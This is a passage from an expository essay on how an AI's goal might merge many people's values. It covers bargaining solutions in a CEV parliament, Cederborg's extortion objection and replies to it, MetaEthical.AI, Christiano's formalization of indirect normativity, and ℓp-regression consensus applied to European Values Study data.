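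They would also have to decide how much to put to a single vote. When delegates vote on one narrow question at a time, the parliament's preferences can form a cycle, as under ordinary majority voting. Narrow votes can also miss good trades. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example with two separate choices and two equally probable moral theories, each with more at stake in a different choice. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, they settle each with a coin flip, which is worth 0 on average to each theory. If they bargain over both together, each gives way on the choice where it has less at stake, and the result is worth 9 out of a possible 10 to each. A CEV should therefore hold one vote on the AI's entire policy, meaning its rule for what to do in every situation. Newberry and Ord accept that a single vote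 on everything is the soundest version in theory but too complex to offer much practical guidance.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The parliament is a metaphor until someone specifies which deal the delegates reach. The mathematician John Nash gave the standard answer in 1950. Let dᵢ be the utility that person i gets if bargaining fails. Together these values form the disagreement point. Among all the available lotteries x that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution picks the one that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

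(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ).

Doubling all of Chloe's utilities doubles every one of these products, so the same lottery still wins. Adding a constant to her utilities has no effect, because it cancels in the subtraction. The rule therefore works without deciding how her scale compares with Ana's, but it requires a disagreement point. In an ordinary negotiation, this is what would actually happen if the talks failed, such as a strike or a lost sale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that imaginary bargaining has no such fact to rely on, so someone has to choose the disagreement point.

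One possible baseline is each person's utility in their worst available future, which is zero for Ana, Ben and Chloe. A and C each leave somebody with no gain over this baseline, so their products are zero. The product for B is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245, and no lottery gives a higher product, so B wins.

The starting values could instead come from Bostrom's parliament. If the delegates fail to agree, each votes for their own favourite, and the supposed lottery picks one vote at random, with equal chances for each. Ana and Ben would choose A and Chloe would choose C, so the result is A with probability two thirds and C with probability one third. The starting values are then 0.667 for Ana and Ben and 0.333 for Chloe.

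B still improves on this for everyone, but Ana and Ben gain only 0.033 each, while Chloe gains 0.167. Giving A some probability p, and B the rest, evens this out. Ana and Ben's gains become 0.033 + 0.3p, and Chloe's becomes 0.167 − 0.5p. The rule maximises

(0.033 + 0.3p)² × (0.167 − 0.5p),

which is largest when p is about 0.185.

| Disagreement point | Solution | Ana and Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
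| Everyone's worst future | B for certain | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random dictator | 18.5% A, 81.5% B | 0.76 | 0.41 |

Ana and Ben do better in the second case because they would lose less if bargaining broke down. The same lottery would also maximise a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain. Chloe's weight is 1.2 times Ana's, which is the multiplier at which A and B tie. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and bargaining in effect derives them from the disagreement point.

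A different bargaining rule can also change the answer. The well-known Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could get. When everyone starts from zero, it picks B with probability 83% and C with probability 17%, which gives each person 0.58. Chloe does better than under Nash's rule, and Ana and Ben do worse.

### Lotteries and unwanted options

Nash's rule can rank a lottery above all of its possible outcomes, which a weighted sum never does. If six people want the same slice of pie and get nothing without a deal, the rule selects a die roll, because the product of their expected gains is largest when each has a one-in-six chance of getting the slice.

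Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less pleased with this feature. Suppose a donor is torn between a charity for the poor and one for animals, and the moral value of each gift is proportional to its size. Nash's rule recommends splitting the money, but it rates a suitably weighted coin flip for the entire sum just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people drawn to splitting would be equally happy with the flip. The difference matters more in CEV, where there may be only one draw. Under the lottery above, Chloe has an 18.5% chance of ending up permanently in A, her worst future.

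Adding an option that nobody wants may also change the solution, depending on the disagreement point. Future D is worth −1 to Ana and Ben and 0 to Chloe, and everyone likes it less than B. If the disagreement point is each person's worst future, adding D lowers Ana and Ben's starting values to −1, and the solution moves from B to a lottery with a 14% chance of C. If D is worth −9 to them, the solution is C. Rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1 produced the same distortion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to choose a disagreement point that such options can't move. The random-dictator point meets this condition, since nobody would choose D. It also treats everyone alike and follows naturally from Bostrom's vote, so it seems a good choice unless somebody's favourite future is one in which others suffer.

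### Cederborg's objection

Thomas Cederborg, an AI researcher, describes such a case in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He assumes that extrapolation works perfectly and that each person's delegate represents them faithfully. In his example, a few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt these heretics as much as possible. The fanatics hold this moral view sincerely, even after reflection, and are not using it as a bargaining tactic.

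The delegates then reason as follows:

1. The fanatics' delegates believe that every vote for the maximum punishment gives it some chance of happening. With no deal, they will vote for it.

2. The heretics' delegates believe this too. Because an enormously powerful AI would carry out the punishment, even a small chance of it is terrible for the people they represent.

3. The fanatics would exchange a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics can remove the threat only by voting for the lesser punishment themselves.

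4. Most of them do, so it wins, and the AI carries it out.

The lesser punishment could still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates vast numbers of minds for each heretic to care about and then torments them. The only limit is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse, which he considers safe to assume.

In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and puts numbers on it. Suppose that 1% of people would create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad for the others as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to them and nothing is worth 0, the random-dictator point gives them

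0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

They would therefore accept a future worth nothing to them, and the hostile 1% could demand everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The calculation settles what the majority would accept, but not what a particular bargaining rule would choose. To find that out, take 100 people, one of them hostile, and add a compromise called Surrender, in which the hostile person gets all the resources but harms nobody:

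| Future | Each of 99 people | The hostile person |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0 |
| Surrender | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hell | −100 | 1 |

The hostile person's starting value is 0.01, from a 1% chance of Hell, so they would reject Good. Some concession is unavoidable, and its size depends on both the rule and the disagreement point:

| Disagreement point | Bargaining rule | Chance of Surrender |
|---|---|---|
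| Random dictator | Nash | 3% |
| Random dictator | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 51% |
| Everyone's worst future | Nash | 100% |
| The AI does nothing, worth 0 to all | Nash | 1% |

Good has the remaining probability in each case. Nash's rule is fairly resistant here because it multiplies everyone's gains, and Surrender would reduce 99 of them and increase only one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks this protection because it equalises the fraction of possible gains each person gets, however many people are on each side. Using everyone's worst future as the starting point is even more dangerous than using the random dictator, because it treats Hell as certain if the talks fail.

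Nash bargaining protects less against larger threats. With a random dictator, Surrender becomes certain once Hell is nearly 10,000 times as bad as the good future is good. If the compromise is instead a punishment worth −100 to everyone else, the punishment becomes certain once Hell is about a million times as bad. Cederborg's argument allows for ratios of this size because he puts no limit on what the AI could devise. His version is therefore more damaging to Nash bargaining than Yudkowsky's figure of 100 suggests.

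Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a similar weakness in bargaining among moral theories. Nash's rule can select the option ranked highest by a theory with 1% probability if failing to agree would be only slightly worse than that option by the theory's own standards, but far worse by the rival theory's. They leave open whether any real case meets this condition. Cederborg's fanatics meet it because their threat sets the disagreement point.

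### Replies to the objection

Several readers of Cederborg's post objected to the argument. One called it a type of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determines a decision. With bounded utilities, the lesser and the maximum punishment would be almost equally bad, so the threat would have little effect. Cederborg answers that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is too large to count as Pascal's mugging. He concedes that heretics would not agree to the lesser punishment if it was already close to the worst possible for them, but he expects an unconstrained AI to find something much worse. This is partly a disagreement about human psychology. A bound would keep the ratio from growing without limit, but in the example a ratio of 100 is already enough to give the hostile person three times a proportional share.

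Another commenter expects true fanatics to be rare, arguing that people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would give up the idea on reflection. Rarity helps a good deal under Nash's rule. If one person in 1,000 is hostile, Hell must be about a million times as bad before Surrender becomes certain, because making the group ten times smaller multiplies the required ratio by about a hundred. Cederborg replies that the parliament would reward the wish to hurt others in any population, and would give the biggest reward to whoever held that wish most firmly. This would be a bad way to distribute influence even if no one were tortured, as a milder case shows. Steve wants everyone else punished but will settle for extra resources, and the crueller the punishment he has in mind, the more he gets for giving it up.

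The same commenter suggested excluding fanatics altogether. This would work if designers could identify them, but excluding them makes it harder for people to agree on a goal for the AI, and easier agreement was one of the attractions of counting everyone.

A third proposal was to let people delete others' knowledge of them, and to forbid any outcome that includes someone who doesn't consent to being there. Cederborg says that fanatics would object to any AI that let heretics escape, whether or not they remembered the heretics, and that the AI could carry out the lesser punishment even with the heretics gone. This answers the first half of the proposal well but the second half less convincingly, since the minds created for punishment would hardly consent to it either.

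One commenter doubted that imaginary baselines matter much, because powerful states will compare any proposal with what they could get by force and would be unlikely to accept this one. Cederborg agrees that the parliamentary version is now probably politically impossible. He worries more about other proposals with similar but unnoticed faults.

### Changing the baseline or the preferences

The obvious remedy is to use what would happen if the AI did nothing as the disagreement point, but this may not work. It reduced the hostile person's share to 1% in the example, which assumed that this person was no worse off in the good future than with no AI. Cederborg's fanatics think that a world shaped by an AI that lets heretics go unpunished is dark. If they would rather have no AI than live in that world, and no amount of resources would change their minds, then no good future is a gain for everyone,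 and a handful of people can veto all of them.

Dropping the pretended lottery and letting the majority rule would also end the threat. But as Cederborg notes, any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, which is what Bostrom introduced the lottery to prevent.

Cederborg's own fix changes which preferences enter the bargaining, but not the bargaining itself. A preference about Steve counts only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule applies to preferences about anyone else.

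In the example, this removes the hostile person's wish for Hell. If they value Surrender only for the resources, Surrender becomes their favourite future. The random-dictator point then gives everyone else 0.99 instead of −0.01. The outcome is a 1% chance of Surrender, which is in proportion to the hostile person's share of the population and no longer depends on the size of the former threat.

This is an improvement, but applying the rule requires a way to tell whom a preference is about. A wish to restrain a violent man is about him, and he may not approve of it, but it is also about his victims. The AI could count the wish as concern for them or discard it as interference with him. The rule also protects only the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. If someone wanted to create artificial minds and make them suffer, with no wish to upset anyone alive, that preference might not be about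 any protected person. Cederborg offers the rule as only one way to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He considers that influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and grants that it will often be unclear whether a proposal provides it.

He also thinks that the rule takes the design outside CEV. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), he extends his criticism to AIs that obey majority preferences, and in a comment on his earlier post he argues that no AI carrying out humanity's extrapolated volition could give each person this kind of influence. That claim seems too strong, because CEV needs some merging rule F, and the repair can be written as a filter on extrapolated preferences before F is applied. However, the filter would sometimes make the AI act against a wish that most people still hold after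 reflection, which conflicts with the original idea of doing what people coherently want.

### The contributors' vote

Yudkowsky designed the contributors' yes-or-no vote, and the fallback that follows a "no", to guard against a callous majority. This safeguard might also stop Cederborg's fanatics, depending on the details given on Arbital.

The AI weights the contributors' extrapolated volitions by how much each person contributed, and derives a single answer from them. The contributors can't edit the result. The AI removes any thought that the fallback might suit them better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. It also deletes everyone else's worries about this check, because those worries might affect how they bargain.

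The fallback leaves out any part of a person that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's volitions and welfare. Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in this, because someone who thinks it acceptable to override others has little reason to object when it happens to them.

The safeguard would probably work against mass torture. Contributors who are not fanatics would reject the lesser punishment, and the fallback would then remove the wishes behind the threat. The vote also keeps fanatical contributors from threatening the others with Hell, because the ballot offers only "yes" and "no". But Arbital does not specify how the AI should merge the contributors' volitions into one answer, so the safeguard needs its own aggregation rule. Weighting by contribution also gives the most power to whoever paid for or built the most, which would be dangerous if that person were hostile.

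It does much less against moderate extortion. A future in which hostile people receive three times their share, or even half of everything, may not be too horrible to allow, and the contributors must judge it without considering whether the fallback would be fairer, so they could well accept it. The fallback's test could also miss some fanatics. A fanatic who sincerely believed that punishment was good for heretics' souls would, in a sense, care about their welfare, and might remain in the second round with the same threat.

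Cederborg argues more generally that a check that might fail can't justify aiming an AI at a bad goal. The contributors' vote is more than an off switch, because its fallback changes what the AI would do, but it still acts only after the bargaining has produced something terrible. His filter keeps the threat out of the bargaining. The two could work together, with the filter removing hostile wishes and the vote catching cases where the filter misidentified whom a wish was about.

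## MetaEthical.AI: a specification that runs from brains to a social objective

Weighted sums and bargaining both take utilities as given, so neither explains how an AI would learn that B is worth 0.7 to Ana. June Ku, who had experience in academic philosophy and programming, released MetaEthical.AI in 2019 as an attempt to write the whole process in code, from physical descriptions of people and their brains to a goal for an AI.

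In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku introduces the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which nobody can build because it needs unlimited computation. Ku also assumes unlimited computation, along with a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. A causal model specifies how each variable depends on others, and therefore what would happen if one were changed. Ku imagines an oracle supplying these models, though whole-brain emulations would probably do. The restriction to adults departs from CEV, which counts small children.

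Ku wrote the specification in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, and later in 2019 published an outline in English, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*.

### From brain states to preferences

A causal model of a brain contains only physical states that cause other physical states, not beliefs or preferences. The program finds beliefs and preferences by choosing a decision algorithm that describes the brain as having degrees of belief and preferences and acting on them. A function f translates brain states into states of the algorithm. Letting the brain run and then translating the result must give the same decision as translating first and then running the algorithm.

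f(what the brain does next) = what the algorithm does next, starting from f(the brain's state now).

Many useless algorithms would pass, including a list of what the brain does in response to every possible input, so Ku adds further criteria. A good algorithm describes the brain's behaviour briefly, which rules out the list. It also has consistent probabilities, picks sensible means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as it can. If Fred reaches for box A but goes after diamonds everywhere else, these criteria favour an algorithm in which he wants the diamond and is wrong about the boxes over one in which he wants an empty box.

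The program must then work out what the beliefs and preferences are about. On Ku's account, the simplest mental states refer only to the brain's own sensory states. A brain comes to refer to outside things by reasoning in terms such as "the cause of this and that sensory state".

One commenter doubted that what is inside a head could settle this. A thermostat's spring closes a switch at a certain temperature, but whether the thermostat "wants" the room warmer or cooler depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replies that there is more to meaning than what a term refers to. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals and still mean different things. The program takes from the brain a rule that gives the term's referent in each possible world. It then finds the actual referent using its model of the actual world, which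 includes facts such as what the switch controls.

### Many continuations of one person

Ku wants the AI to act on people's rational utility functions rather than their present preferences. A person's rational utility function is the one their decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions and nothing unrelated distorted its values. The person's own higher-order standards for what to value and how to decide determine which decisions are better. Fred, for example, wants Steve dead but holds the standard that hatred never justifies killing.

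Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think the brain too messy for that. The later version simulates every possible continuation of the person and weights each one by three things:

- **Optimality:** how well its decisions about what to value satisfy the person's higher-order standards.
- **Agential identity:** how free it is of changes in value that come from other causes, such as noise, bias or mere association.
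- **Likelihood:** how probable the continuation is.

Suppose that in one continuation Fred stops hating Steve because he reflects on his belief about hatred, and in another because of a head injury. He is equally peaceful in both, but the second continuation gets less weight because it preserves less of his identity. Ku warns that without this weighting, the simulation could reveal the dispositions of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".

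A commenter asked how the program could tell a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered by defining a distortion as any change in values that does not come from satisfying higher-order standards. This definition is clear enough in Fred's two cases, but less clear for someone who becomes kinder after a bereavement, partly by thinking about it and partly because grief changes people. Applying it also depends on having first found the right standards.

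The continuations of one person will not all agree, so the program has to merge them. It uses a social welfare function, an aggregation rule of the kind economists use for whole societies, and Ku calls the process a parliamentary procedure. The program therefore merges values twice, first among the possible later versions of Ana and then among Ana, Ben and Chloe. The first merger is a literal case of David Manheim's suspicion that the problems of merging people's values also arise within a single person.

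The second merger has to reconcile differences between people's values. Ku mostly doesn't believe in norms that bind every possible agent, and expects humans' values to overlap a good deal because of their shared evolution but still differ in subtle ways. The program also extrapolates each brain on its own, so it separates extrapolation from merging more than Yudkowsky does when he asks what people would want if they had grown up together.

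### What "center of gravity" means

Before the second merger, the program restates each person's utilities in terms of things in the world. Ana's preferences first appear as expressions in Ana's head, and nobody can combine those with the expressions in Chloe's. Ku says that this step makes interpersonal comparison possible. It does so only in a narrow sense, because it ensures that Ana and Chloe are ranking the same futures but does not determine whether Ana cares more about A than Chloe cares about C.

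The last step applies a social welfare function to the restated utilities. Ku says this function might be thought of as choosing a "center of gravity" between them. The utilities are ordinal, so they carry only each person's ranking of outcomes. The function uses distances between rankings to produce one complete ranking for the group.

A common way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. In physics, a centre of gravity is the point with the smallest total squared distance from all the masses, but one could also minimise the plain total. The choice matters for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana and Ben rank A over B over C, and Chloe ranks them the other way round:

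| Group ranking | Distance from Ana and from Ben | Distance from Chloe | Total | Total of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 |

The plain total gives the majority's ranking. Squaring the distances penalises a large distance from any one person, so it moves the result towards Chloe's ranking and gives a tie between a ranking with A on top and one with B on top.

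Working with rankings has one clear advantage over bargaining. In the example of 99 ordinary people and one who wants Hell for the rest, both versions of the rule rank the good future first, however terrible Hell is. The hostile person cannot use Hell as a bargaining threat, because the rule has no disagreement point and does not measure how bad an outcome is. But it also does not measure how strongly a decent minority feels, which Yudkowsky wanted coherence to reflect.

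### Gambles and the list of outcomes

A commenter found a gap in this step. Suppose the AI must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. It can't decide from a ranking of the three outcomes alone, and an AI that acts under uncertainty faces choices like this all the time. Ku agreed that the utilities would probably have to rank lotteries as well as outcomes.

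The change would bring back useful information that a ranking of A, B and C leaves out. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe all prefer B to a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The gamble is worth 0.6 to Ana and Ben, who value B at 0.7, and 0.4 to Chloe, who values B at 0.5. But there are infinitely many lotteries, so the designers couldn't measure the distance between two people's rankings by counting the pairs on which they disagree. They would have to decide how much each kind of gamble contributes to the distance. They would also have to restrict the candidates to rankings that obey the expected-utility axioms, because a ranking can be close to everyone's without obeying them.

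The same commenter pointed out that the compromise varies with the AI's ontology, its list of possible outcomes. Suppose the list contains two versions of A that differ by the position of one grain of sand. Nobody cares about the grain, so everyone ranks the two versions equally, but each disagreement about A now counts twice. Under the squared rule, this breaks the tie in favour of B, A, C. If the list has two versions of C instead, the winner is A, C, B. So the order of A and B can depend on how finely the AI describes C, which is the kind of dependence that Arrow's independence condition forbids.

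Ku replies that this initial version takes the ontology as given, perhaps from an oracle or from the AI's own model of the world. This reply postpones a serious problem. A complete low-level model distinguishes futures by microscopic details, and the number of microscopic versions of a future is unrelated to how much people care about it.

Most of the specification's detail is about extrapolation. The outline covers the causal models, the criteria for a decision algorithm, and successive approximations to a rational utility function, but gives only one sentence to merging different people's values. This imbalance matters more because the program also uses the social welfare function earlier, to combine each person's continuations. A fault in that function would therefore distort individual people's values before it distorted the compromise between them.

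### Objections and replies

Some readers worried about how much the project assumes in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Ku describes the research as neutral on what people's highest standards are, since it only specifies how an AI should identify them. The unofficial guess is that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together. But the specification does assume that those standards settle what a person ought to do. Someone who thinks cruelty would be wrong even for a person whose highest standards endorsed it will reject the design at its first step.

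Ku grants that a built-in metaethical theory may be brittle, and suggests having the AI check it. The AI could test whether our concept of "ought" matches the theory in its code, show its reasoning, and attempt unrelated philosophical problems so that people can judge its competence. Ideally it would start with an adequate theory and revise it into the correct one. The last two checks seem more useful than the first, because the AI would rely on Ku's theory of how brain states get their content to find out what people mean by "ought", and a mistake in that theory could carry over into the test's result.

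A related dispute concerns whether that theory identifies the right beliefs and desires. Ku holds that physical states count as beliefs or desires when they play the right role, and that good explanations of a brain's behaviour reveal that role. A commenter asked for whom the explanation has to be good. A being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict which button a person will press without mentioning desires. The commenter would want to tell such a being to model people by their own standards for what counts as a desire. Ku's criteria direct the program to look for beliefs and preferences, but a very short description of a brain could meet those criteria and still be one that the brain's owner would not recognise.

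Another objection is that people's moral views may depend more on status games than on any fundamental norms, and some of these games reward people for refusing to reconsider. A commenter asked what the algorithm would do with the many people who want to freeze their views for this reason. Ku agrees that status games shape people's beliefs, but treats their influence as one more distortion to screen out. Conscious desires and first-order moral views count for little unless they meet the standards that people implicitly appeal to when they reflect.

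This works for someone who clings to a view to impress friends and would be embarrassed to admit it, but not if the game has shaped the standards themselves. A person brought up to regard doubt as a sin may hold, at the highest level, that nobody should revise their faith. The program would then count a continuation in which that person refuses to reconsider as a good one. The commenter also suspected that fundamental norms leave a great deal undecided. If so, a person's continuations will vary widely even without distortion, and the outcome will depend largely on the weights and the merging rule.

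The most obvious complaint is that nobody can run the program. One reader welcomed it as a schema but wondered how many scientific breakthroughs a line like "map each brain to its rational self's values" would require. Ku replied by asking for an example of a function that no one knows how to compute. Ku knew of only one, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output), which a finite approximation could replace. The rest is computable in principle, though its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". Automated tests covered about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, and Ku expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor.

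Ku doesn't propose running the code as it stands. A practical AI would use heuristics and ordinary data about people to approximate the specification. This is a sensible use for an ideal, but it makes errors hard to find because no one can run the ideal and check the output. The gap over lotteries was significant, and a reader found it by thinking about what the output was for.

### Christiano's single deliberator

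Christiano had already tried to define an AI's goal precisely, without listing any values, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying how to work out what is good and leaving the answer to that process. Christiano offered his version as the first precise goal he knew of that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

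The proposal first defines a mathematical model of one human brain as the simplest model that fits a record of that person's inputs and outputs. It then places the modelled person in an imaginary environment with enormous computing power and as much time as they need. The AI's utility is whatever this process would eventually output. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay, compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below some gigantic figure. The definition is exact even if no one can calculate the number. Similarly, the AI would not have to run the deliberation if it could reason about the outcome.

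The definition needs no merging rule because it uses only one person's judgement, and other people's values count as much as that person thinks they should. If Ana is that person, the AI will create future A unless she concludes that she owes Chloe something better. She may decide to simulate Ben and Chloe and ask them, to adopt CEV, or to invent a fairer procedure than any proposed so far.

This makes the proposal less dependent on a theory of ethics, which is why one reader preferred it to MetaEthical.AI. Ku objects that simulating the whole person keeps their biases along with their moral reasoning. The simulated people might never overcome their moral blind spots, slowly go insane in such strange circumstances, or develop values that no longer reflect the originals'. Ku would rather isolate good moral reasoning and extrapolate only that, and is unwilling to trust any single human with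 stakes this high, since even the most virtuous people in history look badly flawed in hindsight. One advantage of Christiano's approach is that a person with centuries to think can notice and correct a mistake in metaethics, while Ku's program can do so only if its theory already allows for the correction.

Christiano later acknowledged a reader's concern that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about anything as abstract as this definition. He also worried, though less, that hypothetical people who live very differently from real ones might reach bad conclusions. His later version therefore defines utility through questions about people who live in the real world under the protection of their AI.

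*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that some of the design's seemingly technical settings are ethical choices. Someone has to choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even leaving hunger out of the model is a moral decision, because hunger makes people less charitable but may also help them feel for others. The choice of brain would also be very controversial. One way to avoid it is to simulate many people, or everyone, and look for a consensus among their answers, which the essay describes as a step towards CEV. This would again require an aggregation rule.

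## The nearest consensus: merging value systems by ℓp-regression

Ku's program ends by picking the group ranking closest to everyone's individual rankings. The same approach works for richer descriptions of what people value, as long as we can measure the distance between two descriptions.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered an informal version of this approach as a replacement for CEV. He describes each person by a "gobs", short for goal and belief set, which includes beliefs because the meaning of a goal usually depends on what the person believes. The AI would look for one gobs that is logically consistent, brief to state, supported by evidence and, on average, similar to those of the whole population.

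This proposal leaves out extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred plans to murder Steve, but Yudkowsky's reasoning removes the murder from Fred's volition. Goertzel answers with another example, in which Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and hopes one day to be above lust. An AI could use the same reasoning to remove the marriage. Goertzel would be very wary of an AI that did this and told him it was what he really wanted. He uses "volition" to mean what people actually choose, so in his sense Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

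The marriage example is a fair warning about extrapolation, but the murder example is still a problem for aggregated volition, which includes every hatred unchanged and reduces its influence only by averaging. Goertzel concedes that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. He suggests sampling people's goals while they are in a reflective mood, which would help with rage but not with calm, settled hatred.

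His better argument comes from experiments with a reasoning program. When he repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time, the result was sometimes very different from the original set, even though there was a consistent set close to the original. Extrapolation might drift from people's original values in the same way. The experiments are weak evidence about human reflection, but they show why one might look for the nearest acceptable answer, which people are more likely to recognise as theirs.

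Goertzel left open how to measure similarity and how to average it. He mentions a "p'th-power average" as one option, where the user chooses p. A formal model with the same adjustable p appeared in 2022.

### Value systems as tables of numbers

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) represents a person's value system by two tables. The first records how far the person judges that performing each action promotes or demotes each value, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a separate number for not performing it. Two people can hold the same value and fill in this table differently. For example, wearing black to a funeral shows respect in Western cultures, while Asian cultures may favour white.

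The second table compares values with one another on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. A grade of 0.75 for environmental protection over economic development means a clear but not overwhelming preference for environmental protection.

The consensus value system is the pair of tables that lies closest to everyone's. Let wᵢ be the weight of person i, rᵢ that person's number for some entry, and x the consensus number for the same entry. The model chooses the consensus that minimises

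[ Σ wᵢ × |rᵢ − x|ᵖ ]^(1/p),

where the sum runs over all people and all entries. It does this once for the judgements and once for the preferences.

The parameter p, which can be any number from 1 upwards, determines how much large disagreements matter. If one gap is twice as large as another, it counts twice as much when p = 1, four times as much when p = 2 and eight times as much when p = 3. At p = ∞ only the largest gap counts, and the model makes that gap as small as possible.

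This kind of distance is called a p-norm, or ℓp-norm, and fitting numbers by minimising it is ℓp-regression. To put the problem in that form, Lera-Leri and colleagues stack everyone's entries into one list b and minimise ‖Ax − b‖ₚ. In ordinary regression, A would contain explanatory variables such as age or income. Here it only repeats the unknown consensus x once for each person, so that Ax − b compares x with each person's entries. They multiply each person's block of A and b by wᵢ^(1/p) to account for that person's weight.

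When p = 2, the answer is the weighted mean. For a single entry, the quantity to minimise is Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − x)². Its slope is −2 Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − x), which is zero when

x = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

For p = 1 and p = ∞, linear programming finds an answer. For other values of p, the algorithm is iteratively reweighted least squares. Since |gap|ᵖ equals |gap|ᵖ⁻² times the square of the gap, the algorithm treats |gap|ᵖ⁻² as a temporary weight, solves the easy p = 2 problem, recalculates the weights from the new gaps, and repeats.

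Earlier versions of this method often failed to converge when p was above 3. *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression* (Adil, Peng and Sachdeva, 2019) gives a version with a proof that it converges for every finite p from 2 upwards. Lera-Leri and colleagues use this version and describe the guarantee as covering any p, but the proof doesn't cover values between 1 and 2. This gap hardly matters in practice because, for any finite p, the best number for one entry doesn't depend on the other entries. A computer can solve for each entry separately, as a simple problem with one unknown, so merging the tables takes little computation once they exist.

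### Thirty-four countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the model on data from the European Values Study, a large survey of public attitudes. They treated each of 34 countries as one person with two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and considered two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. They meant the example as a simplified illustration and claimed no realistic insight into European values.

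A country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness is the share of its respondents who call religion important in their lives, which ranges from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. Those respondents' views of divorce and of same-sex couples as parents determine how the two actions are judged under religiosity, and the other respondents' views determine how they are judged under permissiveness.

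The researchers ran the model with equal weights for all countries and again with weights proportional to population. A later paper by an overlapping team, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), added results for p = 2 and p = 3. The consensus preference for religiosity over permissiveness came out as follows:

| p | Equal weights | Population weights |
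|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the European consensus favours permissiveness over religiosity at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity over permissiveness from p = 3. Large countries such as Germany, France and Britain favour permissiveness, and they have more influence on the result when p is low. As p rises, the consensus moves towards Georgia, the country furthest from the rest. At p = 1, the weights also reverse the judgement on adoption by same-sex couples. Under both values, the consensus is against it if countries count equally and for it if they are weighted by population.

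The 0.504 in the first row is only one of many equally good answers. Seventeen countries have a preference of 0.48 or lower, and the other seventeen have 0.51 or higher. At p = 1, every x between 0.48 and 0.51 has the same total distance from the countries, because moving x within that range brings it closer to seventeen of them and takes it further from the other seventeen by the same amount. The solver returned 0.504, which slightly favours religiosity, but 0.49 would have fit equally well and favoured permissiveness.

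### Why weights vanish at p = ∞

Both columns of the table end at 0.580, so Germany has no more influence there than Iceland. This happens because the formula takes a root, after which a person's weight multiplies their gap by wᵢ^(1/p). A weight of one tenth shrinks a gap to 10% of its size when p = 1, to 32% when p = 2, to 79% when p = 10 and to 98% when p = 100. As p approaches infinity, every positive weight comes to have the same effect as a weight of 1, so at p = ∞ designers could limit someone's influence only by giving that person zero weight.

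The value of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. The values of the other 32 countries don't affect it as long as they stay within that range. Depending only on the two extremes also makes the rule easy to exploit. If Czechia reported 0 instead of 0.22, the midpoint would fall to 0.47, and the European consensus would favor permissiveness. The same exaggeration would move the equally weighted mean by less than 0.01 and leave the median unchanged.

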